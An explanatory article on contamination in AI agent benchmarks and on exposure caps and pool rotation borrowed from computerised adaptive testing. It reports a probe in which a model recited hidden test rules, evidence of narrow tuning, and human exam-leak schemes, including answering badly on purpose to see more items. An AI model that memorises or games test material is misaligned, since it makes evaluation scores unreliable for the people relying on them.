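# Rotating Task Pools and Exposure Control in AI Agent Benchmarks

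## What are item exposure and benchmark contamination?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it type commands into a terminal, query a database or edit files. It works through a job in many steps instead of giving a single reply. Researchers and developers use benchmarks, which are collections of automatically marked tasks, to compare agents. A high score is good evidence of ability only if the agent worked out its solutions during the test. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model or its developer has contact with the evaluation material, before or during the test, in a way that can raise the score.

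Organisations that examine people have had a similar problem since they moved their exams onto computers. They reuse questions, so candidates who have sat an exam can pass its questions on to later candidates. Testing specialists call a question an item, and the stock of items from which the computer draws each test a pool. An item's exposure rate is the share of administered tests that include it, so an item that appears in 300 of 1,000 tests has an exposure rate of 0.3. Testing organisations limit that rate with exposure caps, for instance by the Sympson-Hetter method, and rotate pools so that no set of questions stays in use for long. The operator of an agent benchmark could do both, but whether this would help depends on how much the benchmark resembles an exam.

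### A task in an agent benchmark

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of tasks that an agent does at a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task in version 2.0: an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. In music-harmony, a task in version 4.0, the instruction is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The environment is a sealed software container with the files and programs the task needs, so every agent starts from the same state. The reference solution shows that the task is possible.

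In the benchmark's official agent program, the model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes. When the agent has finished, a script runs the tests against whatever the agent left behind and writes 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, according to *Meta-Task* (2026), which has an agent write new tasks of this type. In music-harmony, the tests check, among other things, that the four voices stay within certain vocal ranges, but the instruction does not mention those ranges. The benchmark score is the fraction of tasks passed, so an agent that passes 21 of 36 tasks scores 58.3%.

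Other benchmarks give partial credit first and then apply a pass rule. *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 105 tasks, most of them office work, such as preparing for a meeting or reconciling a month of sales. The tools are mostly calls to simulated services (a calendar, an email account, a customer database), and the default limit is 24 turns and 300 seconds. The grader checks the service logs as well as the agent's final text, because an agent can write a fluent report without opening the right records. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with 0.80 needed to pass. On the meeting task, GPT-5.4 failed with 0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed with 0.91. Claude Opus 4.6 led overall, with 70 passes out of 105, but scored 0.05 on the meeting task.

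Other problems besides contamination can make such a score misleading, and some of them lower it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the grader rejected a valid solution or because the task was impossible as set.

### Memorisation and tuning

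*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test questions as contamination, as well as verbatim copies in the training data. Dong and colleagues also include cases where an agent with web access looks up the answer during the run. All of these can lead to memorisation, meaning that the model scores higher on particular tasks because it has had access to them or their solutions.

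The music-harmony task is an example. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list the instructions it had received, and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The reply contained all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests. Across 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the same probe produced at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models were solving tasks without being asked to recite anything, the counts were 9 and 1 out of 63.

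An automatic judge produced these counts from one attempt per task, and a model with general knowledge of music could guess a plausible vocal range. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a result from the researchers Schaeffer and Räuker, who devised the probe. They edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept applying the old rule, which is hard to explain by guessing.

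Tuning, by contrast, means changing a model or agent so that it scores better on a kind of benchmark, whether or not the developer has the exact tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied a large part of tuning, which they call "training on the test task", and they note that it is not malpractice. A developer whose customers want spreadsheets reconciled, for example, will train a model to reconcile them. If a benchmark tests exactly that, the model's score goes up, and its usefulness may too.

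To measure the effect, they compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice benchmarks.

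In a second experiment, the researchers used two more tests, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but a lead appeared when they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Practice at multiple choice explains a lead that depends on the format much better than memory of the questions does.

The two are often hard to tell apart from scores alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a trial with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code another team had slightly altered. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper takes this as a sign of overly narrow tuning. But a model that had memorised the original solutions would also do worse on altered tasks, and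 some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder. Recited text that appears nowhere in the input is much better evidence of memorisation than a drop in the score.

### How an adaptive test chooses questions

The methods for limiting exposure come from computerised adaptive testing, in which the computer picks each question in the light of the answers so far. The point is economy. A strong candidate learns nothing new about herself from twenty easy questions, and neither does the examiner. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

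1. The program estimates the candidate's ability from the answers so far. At the start it has none, so it typically assumes an average candidate.
2. It searches the pool for the item that would tell it most about a person of that ability.
3. The candidate answers, and the program scores the answer.
4. The program updates its estimate.
5. It returns to step 2, unless the test has reached its set length or the estimate is precise enough.

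Step 2 needs a measure of how much an item would tell. The usual one starts from an item response model, a formula for the probability P that a person of ability θ answers an item correctly. In the two-parameter version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. A larger a means a sharper rise. Testing organisations estimate both numbers from trial data before the item is used, and they place ability on a scale where 0 is the average and most people fall between −2 and 2.

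The item's Fisher information at ability θ is then

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

Information adds up over the items in a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item provides the most information about people who have about an even chance of answering it correctly. Sharp items provide much more information because a is squared.

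Take a candidate of average ability, θ = 0, and two items.

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | P at θ = 0 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 4 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.786 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 1 × 0.500 × 0.500 = 0.250 |

Item B matches the candidate's level exactly and item A is somewhat too hard, but A provides about three times as much information, so a program that always picks the most informative item will choose A. A standard error of 0.5 requires a total information of 4, which takes sixteen items like B or about five like A.

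The rule will also choose A for most other candidates. Setting the two information formulas equal shows that A provides more information than B at every ability between about −0.94 and 2.51. If abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 82% of candidates fall in that range. The rule doesn't account for how often A has already appeared, so it keeps choosing items like A day after day while B mostly stays in the pool.

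Exposure is worse at the start of the test. If all candidates begin with the same estimate, they all get the same first question, so its exposure rate is 1. With right-or-wrong scoring, the second question can be only one of two items, and the third one of at most four. The first three questions therefore come from at most seven items, however large the pool is.

In *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, Su, Choe and Chang (2025) measured the effect in simulations with 100 sessions at each ability level. On a 120-item personality questionnaire, the most-informative-item rule used only 8 different items in five-question tests. In twenty-question tests it used 25, so no candidate saw the other 95 items, which the operator had paid to write and calibrate.

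### Why continuous testing makes exposure dangerous

A narrow choice of questions does little harm if everyone sits the exam on the same morning. But a computerised exam usually runs all year, so today's candidates can tell next week's candidates about the questions. Stocking and Lewis (1995), in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, contrast this with paper exams, where the operator controls exposure in advance through rules on reusing test forms and on how often a candidate may resit.

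A small group of test takers can expose most of an exam's questions. In 1994 Kaplan, a company that sells exam preparation, sent 20 employees to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for American graduate schools, once each and remember what they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of its questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). The paper version ran four times a year with different questions each time, but the computerised one ran almost daily, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which owns the exam, could not replace its questions at that pace. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence of compromised results. She later accepted in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*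 by FairTest, an advocacy group that campaigns against such exams.

Kaplan had shown that people could collect the questions, but not that this raised anyone's score. That evidence came in 2002, when ETS found that candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan had been posting remembered GRE questions online. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that an unknown number of these candidates had dramatically improved their verbal scores.

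Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, argued that writing more questions would not solve the problem on its own, because under the exposure controls of the time a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. The selection rule keeps choosing the most informative items, however large the pool is. ETS responded to Kaplan by promising to show each question to a smaller proportion of candidates, which is an exposure limit. Present-day limits can be very tight. *S2A3* (2026), which simulated 100,000 sessions of a high-stakes adaptive test, set a target exposure rate of 1% for the most-used item.

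A fixed agent benchmark is at the opposite extreme. Every run, meaning one administration of the benchmark to one model, includes every task, so every task has an exposure rate of 1. Li and colleagues, for example, gave all 105 tasks to all 13 models they tested. Everyone taking a paper exam on the same day also gets the same questions, but the GRE's owners used a different set on the next test date. A fixed benchmark keeps the same tasks, and developers can run it whenever they like.

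An operator could instead show each run only a sample of tasks from a larger pool and cap how often each task appears. Could these limits prevent memorisation, which is harmful when particular tasks and their solutions leak? Could they also prevent tuning, given that a developer may only need to know what kind of task to expect?

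## How does the Sympson-Hetter method limit exposure, and what does it promise?

The standard method of capping exposure comes from the US armed forces, which use the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) to decide who may enlist. The researchers who prepared its adaptive version first tried a simple remedy. The program picked the first question at random from the five most informative, the second from the best four, the third from the best three and the fourth from the best two, and after that it always took the best one. This made the opening questions harder to predict, but the most informative questions still appeared far too often, as Hetter and Sympson recount in the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006).

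Sympson and Hetter proposed a replacement in 1985. The operator sets the highest acceptable exposure rate in advance, and the program randomly withholds popular items just often enough to keep them near that rate. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002) describes methods built on this idea as the testing industry's de facto standard.

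### Selecting an item and showing it

In an ordinary adaptive test, the program shows whatever item its search turns up. Sympson and Hetter split this into two events. Selection, S, happens when the search finds that an item is the most informative one left for this candidate. Administration, A, happens when the candidate actually gets the item. Nobody gets an item that the program has not selected, so

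P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S).

Here P(S) is the share of candidates for whom the program selects the item, P(A | S) is the share of those candidates who then see it, and P(A) is the item's exposure rate.

The pool, the selection rule and the candidates' abilities together determine P(S). The operator controls P(A | S), which the program stores as a number K for each item. Whenever the program selects an item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives the candidate the item if the number is no larger than K. Otherwise, it sets the item aside for the rest of that candidate's test, moves to the next most informative item and draws again.

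Suppose the program selects an item for 70% of candidates and the cap, r_max, is 0.25. K must then be 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. Out of 1,000 candidates, the program selects the item for 700 and shows it to about 250. An item with P(S) = 0.20 is already under the cap, so its K is 1 and the program shows it every time it is selected.

The method doesn't help the operator choose the cap. For the ASVAB, the researchers copied the exposure of the paper exam. That exam had six forms, and the sections that decide eligibility had different questions in each, so any one question reached a sixth of the candidates. The adaptive version had two forms, so the researchers allowed an exposure rate of 1/3 within each. This cap matched the risk the military already accepted, but the researchers didn't estimate how quickly candidates pass questions on.

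### Why the operator has to simulate

Dividing 0.25 by 0.70 is not enough, because each item's P(S) can change. When the program withholds an item from a candidate, it gives them a different one, whose exposure goes up.

For example, suppose a test has one question, a pool of three items (X, Y and Z) and an exposure cap of 0.40. For 70% of candidates, X is the most informative item, followed by Y and then Z. For the other 30%, the order is Y, Z, X. The operator starts with no restrictions and adjusts K after each round.

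| Round | K for X | K for Y | X's exposure | Y's exposure | Z's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

After round 1 only X is over the cap, so the operator sets its K to 0.40/0.70. In round 2 the program withholds X from 30% of all candidates. Those candidates all get Y instead, which puts Y well over the cap. After another adjustment sends some candidates on to Z, all three items comply.

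In a pool of several hundred items and a test of dozens of questions, nobody can work out these knock-on effects by hand. Hetter and Sympson's procedure finds the K values by repeated simulation:

1. Set K to 1 for every item.
2. Simulate the adaptive test for a large group of artificial candidates. For the ASVAB there were 1,900, with abilities drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item response model supplies their answers.
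3. Count how often the program selected each item, which gives P(S).
4. Where P(S) is above r_max, set K to r_max/P(S). Elsewhere set it to 1.
5. If fewer than n items have a K of 1, where n is the length of the test, raise the n largest values to 1. Otherwise a candidate could run out of items before the end.
6. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when the highest exposure rate in the pool has settled.

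For the arithmetic section of the ASVAB, with a cap of one third, the highest exposure rate was 1.000 in the first round, 0.562 in the second, 0.397 in the third and 0.367 in the fourth. From the fifth round to the tenth, it varied between 0.345 and 0.365, still above the cap.

Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp (2009), in *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing*, explain that the excess occurs because each new K is based on the previous round's P(S), and changing the K values changes P(S) again. Chance probably adds to the excess. With 1,900 simulated candidates, the observed rate for an item whose true rate is exactly one third has a standard error of about 0.011, so the highest observed rate among several dozen such items would be around 0.355 by chance alone.

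van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, analysed the procedure's formal properties and found that the rounds can be slow and need not end at admissible values, meaning values of K that put every item at or below the cap. Two other adjustment rules in the same paper did reach admissible values for all items in a pool from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. An operator who uses the original rule therefore has to check each item's final simulated rate and can't assume that ten rounds are enough.

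The Sympson-Hetter method seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Candidates sometimes get the second- or third-best item, so each test yields a little less information. In the ASVAB simulations, the loss was very small for arithmetic and more noticeable for reading comprehension, where it mostly affected candidates of about average ability.

### The lowest possible cap

However clever the procedure, some caps are out of reach, and the proof takes a few lines. Let I be the number of items in the pool (not to be confused with the information function I(θ)). Each test shows n different items, so N tests produce nN showings in all. Dividing an item's showings by N gives its exposure rate, so the exposure rates of all the items add up to nN/N, which is n. There are I items, and the average exposure rate is therefore

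n/I.

The highest exposure rate can't be below the average, which is n/I, so r_max must be at least n/I. This holds for every selection rule and any number of tests.

Capping the exposure rate at 0.25 on a 50-question test requires a pool of at least 200 items, and capping it at 0.01 requires at least 5,000. In a fixed agent benchmark, every run uses every task, so no cap below 1 is possible. If the operator of Claw-Eval-Live drew 30 of its 105 tasks for each run, the highest exposure rate would be at least about 0.286, however the tasks were chosen.

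If the cap is set at its lower bound, n/I, every item has to appear equally often, so the program cannot select the informative ones more often. To stay efficient, an adaptive test needs a cap well above n/I, or equivalently, a pool much larger than n/r_max.

### From exposure rates to test overlap

Test overlap is the average share of items that two test-takers have in common. It tells a candidate what share of the questions to expect again if a friend has already sat the exam. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) showed that test overlap can be calculated from the exposure rates alone, without comparing every pair of tests.

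Pick two tests at random from a large number of them. If item i has exposure rate rᵢ, the chance that both tests include it is rᵢ². Adding this up over the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by the length of the test gives the mean overlap:

T = Σrᵢ² / n.

The variance of the exposure rates, V, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since the average is n/I,

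V = Σrᵢ² / I − (n/I)².

Solving for the sum of squares gives Σrᵢ² = I·V + n²/I. Put this into the formula for T and the result is

T = (I/n)·V + n/I.

Overlap is therefore lowest, at n/I, when all items have the same exposure rate, and it rises linearly with the variance of the rates. Capping every rate at r_max also keeps the overlap T at or below r_max, because each rᵢ² is then at most r_max·rᵢ and the sum of squares is at most r_max·n.

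The formula assumes many tests. With only N tests, its result is slightly too high because it includes comparisons of a test with itself. The exact figure is (N·T − 1)/(N − 1). For the 7,000 tests that Chen and Ankenmann simulated, the correction is about 0.0001. For 13 tests, the number of models Li and colleagues ran on Claw-Eval-Live, it would lower an overlap of 0.30 to 0.24.

Those simulations used a pool of 360 mathematics items, a 20-question test and a cap of 0.20. "Content balancing" means each test must cover algebra, geometry and other topics in set proportions.

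| How the program chose items | Variance of exposure rates | Mean overlap | Share of pool never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative item | 0.01376 | 30.3% | 60.9% |
| With content balancing | 0.01131 | 25.9% | 63.1% |
| With content balancing and Sympson-Hetter | 0.00229 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| At random | 0.00001 | 5.6% | 0% |

The first row can be checked by hand: 18 × 0.01376 + 0.0556 = 0.303. The average exposure rate was 0.0556 in all four rows, so the whole fall from 30% to under 10% came from spreading exposure more evenly.

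Chen and colleagues also tabulate an earlier simulation of a 30-question test that bears on Wainer's complaint about large pools. With no exposure control, doubling the pool from 360 items to 720 lowered the overlap only from 37% to 34%. With a Sympson-Hetter cap of 0.10, the overlap was about 10% in both pools. The program had used the best items as often as the cap allowed and made little use of the new ones.

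An operator who cares most about overlap can restrict the variance of exposure rates as well as their maximum. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* (2005) extended Sympson-Hetter in this way and controlled both, but ability estimates became less precise when the overlap limit was strict.

### Caps by ability level

Some pairs of candidates can share far more items than the average pair. In the 720-item pool with the Sympson-Hetter cap, the mean overlap was 10%, but two simulated candidates shared 25 of their 30 items. They were probably of similar ability, since an adaptive test gives people of the same level items from the same part of the pool. The cap on overall exposure does not prevent this.

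Consider a difficult item that the program selects for 95% of the ablest tenth of candidates and for 5% of everyone else. Its overall selection rate is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14.

That is well below a cap of 0.25, so K is 1 and the method does not restrict the item. Yet nineteen of twenty top candidates see it. Someone who hopes for a top score and has a friend who got one can be almost sure of seeing it too. In principle, a cap of 0.25 allows every candidate in the top quarter to see the same item.

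Stocking and Lewis addressed this by capping the exposure rate separately at each level of ability. The operator then needs a K for each item at each level, instead of one K per item. If the cap is 0.25 at every level, the program can show the difficult item to no more than a quarter of the top group, and the overall rate drops to at most 0.07 (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05).

In the simulation with 720 items, their later conditional procedure lowered the mean overlap from 10.3% under ordinary Sympson-Hetter to 5.9%, and the largest overlap between any two tests from 25 items to 15. However, it takes more computing time. According to Barrada and colleagues, 10 to 12 rounds of simulation may be enough for a single overall cap, and the operator has to multiply that by the number of ability levels. The n/I bound also applies at every level, since candidates at each level get n items too.

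A candidate's true ability is unknown during the test, so the program can only apply the cap for its current estimate, which may be quite wrong early on. Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, are among those who have since adapted conditional caps to this uncertainty.

### Adjusting exposure while the test is running

All the procedures described so far set K before the first real candidate takes the test. If the operator then removes a faulty item or adds new ones, P(S) changes for the rest of the pool, and the operator has to rerun the simulations from the start. This is a serious drawback for a pool that changes often, as a refreshed benchmark's would.

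van der Linden and Veldkamp's alternative, item eligibility, moves the random draw to the start of the test. For each candidate, the program first decides at random which items are eligible, and it then chooses freely among those. After each test it updates an item's probability of eligibility from the live counts. In the simple case the new probability is r_max divided by the share of eligible candidates who got the item, up to a maximum of 1. Say that an item has been eligible for 400 of the first 1,000 candidates and that 300 of them got it, which is 75%. With a cap of 0.25, its probability of eligibility for the next candidate is 0.25/0.75, or one third. If the item becomes less popular, the probability rises again without any intervention.

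The program can also give old counts less and less weight. If it multiplies them by 0.999 after each test, the probabilities depend in effect on the last 1,000 candidates.

If removing items makes it impossible to assemble a test that meets all the content rules, the program restores every item for that candidate, so the content rules take priority over the exposure cap. Later updates make up for the extra exposure.

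van der Linden and Veldkamp tried this on a former LSAT pool. It had 753 items, many of them in sets attached to a shared passage, and counting each passage once left 353 units whose exposure mattered. The simulated exam had 50 questions and a cap of 0.25. Without control, 38 items or passages went over the cap, with an average exposure rate of 0.70. With control, all stayed below it except for a few chance excesses of less than 0.01, and the effect on the accuracy of scores was negligible. The rates were already stable after 1,000 candidates: nearly all of them differed by less than one percentage point from the rates after 10,000.

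A large exam reaches the 1,000 candidates quickly, but a benchmark that has tested a few dozen models is far short of that number. Until the counts build up, the probabilities of the most popular items can swing widely from one test-taker to the next. Van der Linden and Choi later changed how the method starts up and made it respond faster, and *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities* extended it to caps by ability level.

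A blunter way to enforce a cap, called the restricted method in the testing literature, is to close an item whenever its exposure rate so far has reached r_max and reopen it when the rate drops below r_max. Barrada and colleagues give the example of an item that the program would otherwise show to everyone, under a cap of 0.25. The item goes to the first, sixth and tenth candidates, and then to every fourth candidate. The cap holds almost perfectly, but anyone who spots the pattern can tell which candidates will get the item.

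They also compared the restricted method with Sympson-Hetter and item eligibility on ten simulated pools of 500 items. The restricted method stayed closest to the cap, and Sympson-Hetter did worst. The three methods differed only in the third decimal place in overlap and accuracy, so the main advantages of item eligibility, which they recommend, are that the operator doesn't have to run the simulations and that it is harder to predict.

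### Using more of the pool

The Sympson-Hetter method caps the exposure of popular items. The next-best items are then used more often, but the lowest-ranked items may still never be used. Leroux and Dodd (2016), in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the GPC Model*, found that Sympson-Hetter left 27–28% of one pool unused and about 45–50% of another.

"Randomesque" selection is a simple way to spread use across items. At every step the program picks at random from a small group of the most informative items, say the best six, and no item needs its own K. In Leroux and Dodd's simulations, this left 14% of the first pool and 27–29% of the second unused. The method sets no cap on exposure, so the operator has to check the resulting rates.

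Stratified selection, which Barrada, Mazuela and Olea discuss in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, divides the pool by discrimination (a). The program uses low-discrimination items early in the test and saves high-discrimination items for later, because early estimates of ability are poor and a high-discrimination item provides much information only near its own difficulty. If the candidate's ability is two units away from the difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides information of 0.07, less than the 0.10 from an item with a = 1. When ability and difficulty match, the figures are 1.00 and 0.25. Saving the most discriminating items until the ability estimate improves therefore loses little information, and it gives the less discriminating items some use.

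Operators can also combine a cap with randomness, as the progressive-restricted method does. It weights chance heavily when choosing early questions and gives information more weight later. *Strategies for controlling testlet exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing systems*, a dissertation on tests built from reading passages, found that this method kept exposure rates within the cap and used every passage in the pool. Sympson-Hetter also kept to its cap but used the pool very poorly, and randomesque selection used about 70% of it. Measurement precision was similar for all of them.

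The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, uses a recent hybrid. In *S2A3*, the program picks each item with a probability proportional to

w × (information)^β.

Each item has its own weight w, which serves the same purpose as K, while the exponent β applies to the whole pool. At β = 0 information has no influence, and as β grows the program comes closer to always picking the most informative item. If only items A and B from the earlier example are left, with information of 0.786 and 0.250 for an average candidate, and their weights are equal, the program picks A 50% of the time at β = 0, 76% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 3. Cutting A's weight to 0.3 of B's at β = 1 lowers the 76% to 49%.

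Duolingo's researchers find the weights by simulation, as Sympson and Hetter did. Across their 100,000 simulated sessions, the most exposed items had rates of 1.09% to 1.24%, against a target of 1%. Sampling error can explain an excess of about 0.1 percentage points but is unlikely to explain one of 0.24, and the researchers describe the enforcement as approximate. The highest rate within any one ability group was between 3.5% and 6.0%, well below the separate target of 10% but several times the highest overall rate. Even a very tight overall cap therefore does not eliminate differences in exposure between ability groups.

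### A frequency in an assumed population

The Sympson-Hetter method limits how often each item appears in the long run. If the candidates resemble those in the simulation, and the pool and selection rule stay the same, the share of tests that include any given item will be at most about r_max over many tests. With caps by ability level, the same holds within each level. Each of the conditions on the candidates, pool and selection rule can fail.

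The population is the easiest to get wrong. Take the difficult item from before, which the program selects for 95% of the top group and 5% of the rest. When the top group was a tenth of all candidates, its exposure rate was 0.14 and K was 1. Let the top group grow to 40% and the rate becomes

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The nominal cap is still 0.25, but K is still 1 and the program shows the item to 41% of candidates. The distribution of ability estimates can shift in the same way even if candidates have not improved, because, as Barrada and colleagues point out, people who know some of the questions in advance will get higher estimates. Leaks can therefore undo the calibration that was meant to limit their damage. Item eligibility would bring the rate back down because it works from live counts, but only after more candidates had seen the item.

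An item can leak even when its exposure rate is exactly right. At a rate of 1% over 100,000 sessions, 1,000 people see the question, and any one of them could post it online. If 20 people sit the test independently, the chance that at least one of them sees a given item is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, at an exposure rate of 0.25, and 18% at a rate of 0.01. The lower rate would have made Kaplan's visit to the GRE much less productive, but Kaplan could have sent more people and told some of them to answer badly on purpose so that they would see the easier items as well.

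An item's exposure rate can stay at 0.01 for years while the number of people who have seen the item keeps growing. Van der Linden and Veldkamp therefore suggested a second limit, on how many times an item is shown in total, after which the operator replaces it.

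## What does rotating item pools add?

An exposure cap leaves a leaked question in use, but rotation can limit how long the leak helps candidates. The testing organisation divides its bank (all the items it owns for an exam) into several smaller pools and draws each candidate's test from only one of them. Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* that many adaptive exams do this for security.

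### Building parallel pools

The pools have to be interchangeable, or a candidate's result would depend partly on which pool the test came from. Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002), in *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, build them in two stages. A program first sorts the bank into small sets of near-twins, with as many items in each set as there will be pools. It measures the distance between items i and j as

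δ = |aᵢ − aⱼ| + w|bᵢ − bⱼ|,

where a is discrimination, b is difficulty and w sets how much difficulty counts. With w = 1, an item with a = 1.2 and b = 0.3 is 0.3 away from one with a = 1.1 and b = 0.5. The program looks for the grouping with the smallest total distance. It then sends the members of each set to different pools, in whatever way makes the pools' total information most nearly equal at several levels of ability. The operator can add content rules, such as a minimum number of items of each type in every pool.

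The researchers tried this on 2,131 items from an old LSAT bank, with a 24-question test, 1,000 simulated candidates and no exposure cap. When the program could choose from the whole bank, the most popular item had an exposure rate of 1. With four pools with no items in common, the highest rate was below 0.3. If each candidate gets one of q pools at random, an item in only one pool can reach at most 1/q of candidates in the long run, which is 0.25 here. Ability estimates became slightly less accurate because the program had fewer items to choose from, but the researchers thought a slightly longer test would make up for it.

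The scarcest type of item limits how many pools a bank can support. A rule of thumb from the ETS researcher Martha Stocking is that a pool should hold about twelve times as many items as one test, or 288 for this exam. The bank had enough items for seven such pools but too few of certain types, so Ariel and colleagues made only four.

Separate pools do little for the items that the program rarely picks. In *Optimal Design of Item Pools for Computerized Adaptive Tests*, Stocking and Swanson (1996) describe the underlying conflict between security, which requires showing each item less, and economy, which requires using every item as much as possible. They later proposed letting pools overlap, with often picked items in few pools and rarely picked items in many. Ariel and colleagues tested a version with eight pools. Items with an exposure rate above 0.5 went into only one pool, so each could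 reach about an eighth of candidates, and all other items went into every pool. This spread exposure more evenly than separate pools did, but estimates became less accurate because each pool had few good items.

Overlap weakens security because an item that belongs to every pool is always in use, and anyone who steals it can use it in all of them. Lim (2011), in *The effectiveness of using multiple item pools to increase test security*, simulated a worst case in which every candidate already knew the overexposed items. Scores were more accurate when each of those items belonged to only one pool than when some were shared between pools. This supports Stocking and Swanson's rule of keeping popular items out of the overlap.

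An operator could also keep the bank whole and lower the exposure cap. In *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates*, Barrada, Olea and Abad compared the two approaches on simulated banks of 2,100 items with a 25-question test. Seven separate pools cut the mean test overlap to about a fifth of its level in the undivided bank and raised the typical error of the ability estimate by 0.02. When they set Sympson-Hetter caps that produced the same overlap, the error was only slightly larger. They still recommend rotation, partly because someone who steals the file of questions in use gets one pool instead of the whole bank.

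Rotating among seven pools leaves most pairs of candidates with no shared questions but gives the remaining pairs more than before. Two candidates get the same pool one time in seven, and otherwise they share no questions. Since the average overlap fell to a fifth of its old level rather than a seventh, pairs who get the same pool must share about 1.4 times as many questions as before (7/5).

### When to switch

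The operator can change pools on set dates, so that everyone who sits the exam in the same period gets the same pool. This is simple, but candidates can work out when a pool they know about is in use. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* conjectures that people who cheat often try to time their exam to the pool. Assigning each candidate a pool at random prevents this, but it keeps every pool in use all the time. The operator can also replace each item after a fixed number of showings, similar to the total limit that van der Linden and Veldkamp suggested. Items shown often are then replaced sooner. With 1,000 candidates a month and a limit of 300 showings, an item with an exposure rate of 0.25 lasts about five weeks, and an item with a rate of 0.01 lasts two and a half years.

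The table shows what share of the questions a later candidate would recognise with notes from five friends who sat the exam in the first week and wrote down every question from memory. It assumes that the program has 400 items, asks 40 questions per test, tests 1,000 candidates a month and uses all the items in a pool equally.

| Arrangement | Months 1–3 | Months 4–12 | Showings per item in the year |
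|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 400 all year | 41% | 41% | 1,200 |
| Four pools of 100, one per quarter | 92% | 0% | 1,200 |
| Four pools of 100, assigned at random | 41% on average | 41% on average | 1,200 |
| 400 items at a time, replaced after 300 showings | 41% | 0% | 300 |

With a single pool, each of the five friends sees a tenth of the items, so together they see 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Quarterly pools are a quarter the size, so each friend sees 40% of one pool and together they see 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Their notes are nearly a complete answer key until the end of March and useless from April. Averaged over the year, the notes cover 23% of the items in use instead of 41%, but candidates who sit the exam soon after the friends benefit much more than they would with a single pool.

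Random assignment doesn't change the average, because each friend still has a one-in-ten chance of seeing any given item (1/4 × 0.4), but it makes the results more uneven. There is a 24% chance that no friend had the later candidate's pool, which would make the notes useless. If three friends had it, the candidate recognises 78% of the questions. Wang, Zheng and Chang (2013), in *Does Standard Deviation Matter?*, argue that operators should report this spread as well as the average overlap. They studied multistage tests, which choose whole blocks of questions instead of single ones, and found that separate pools slightly increased the security risk.

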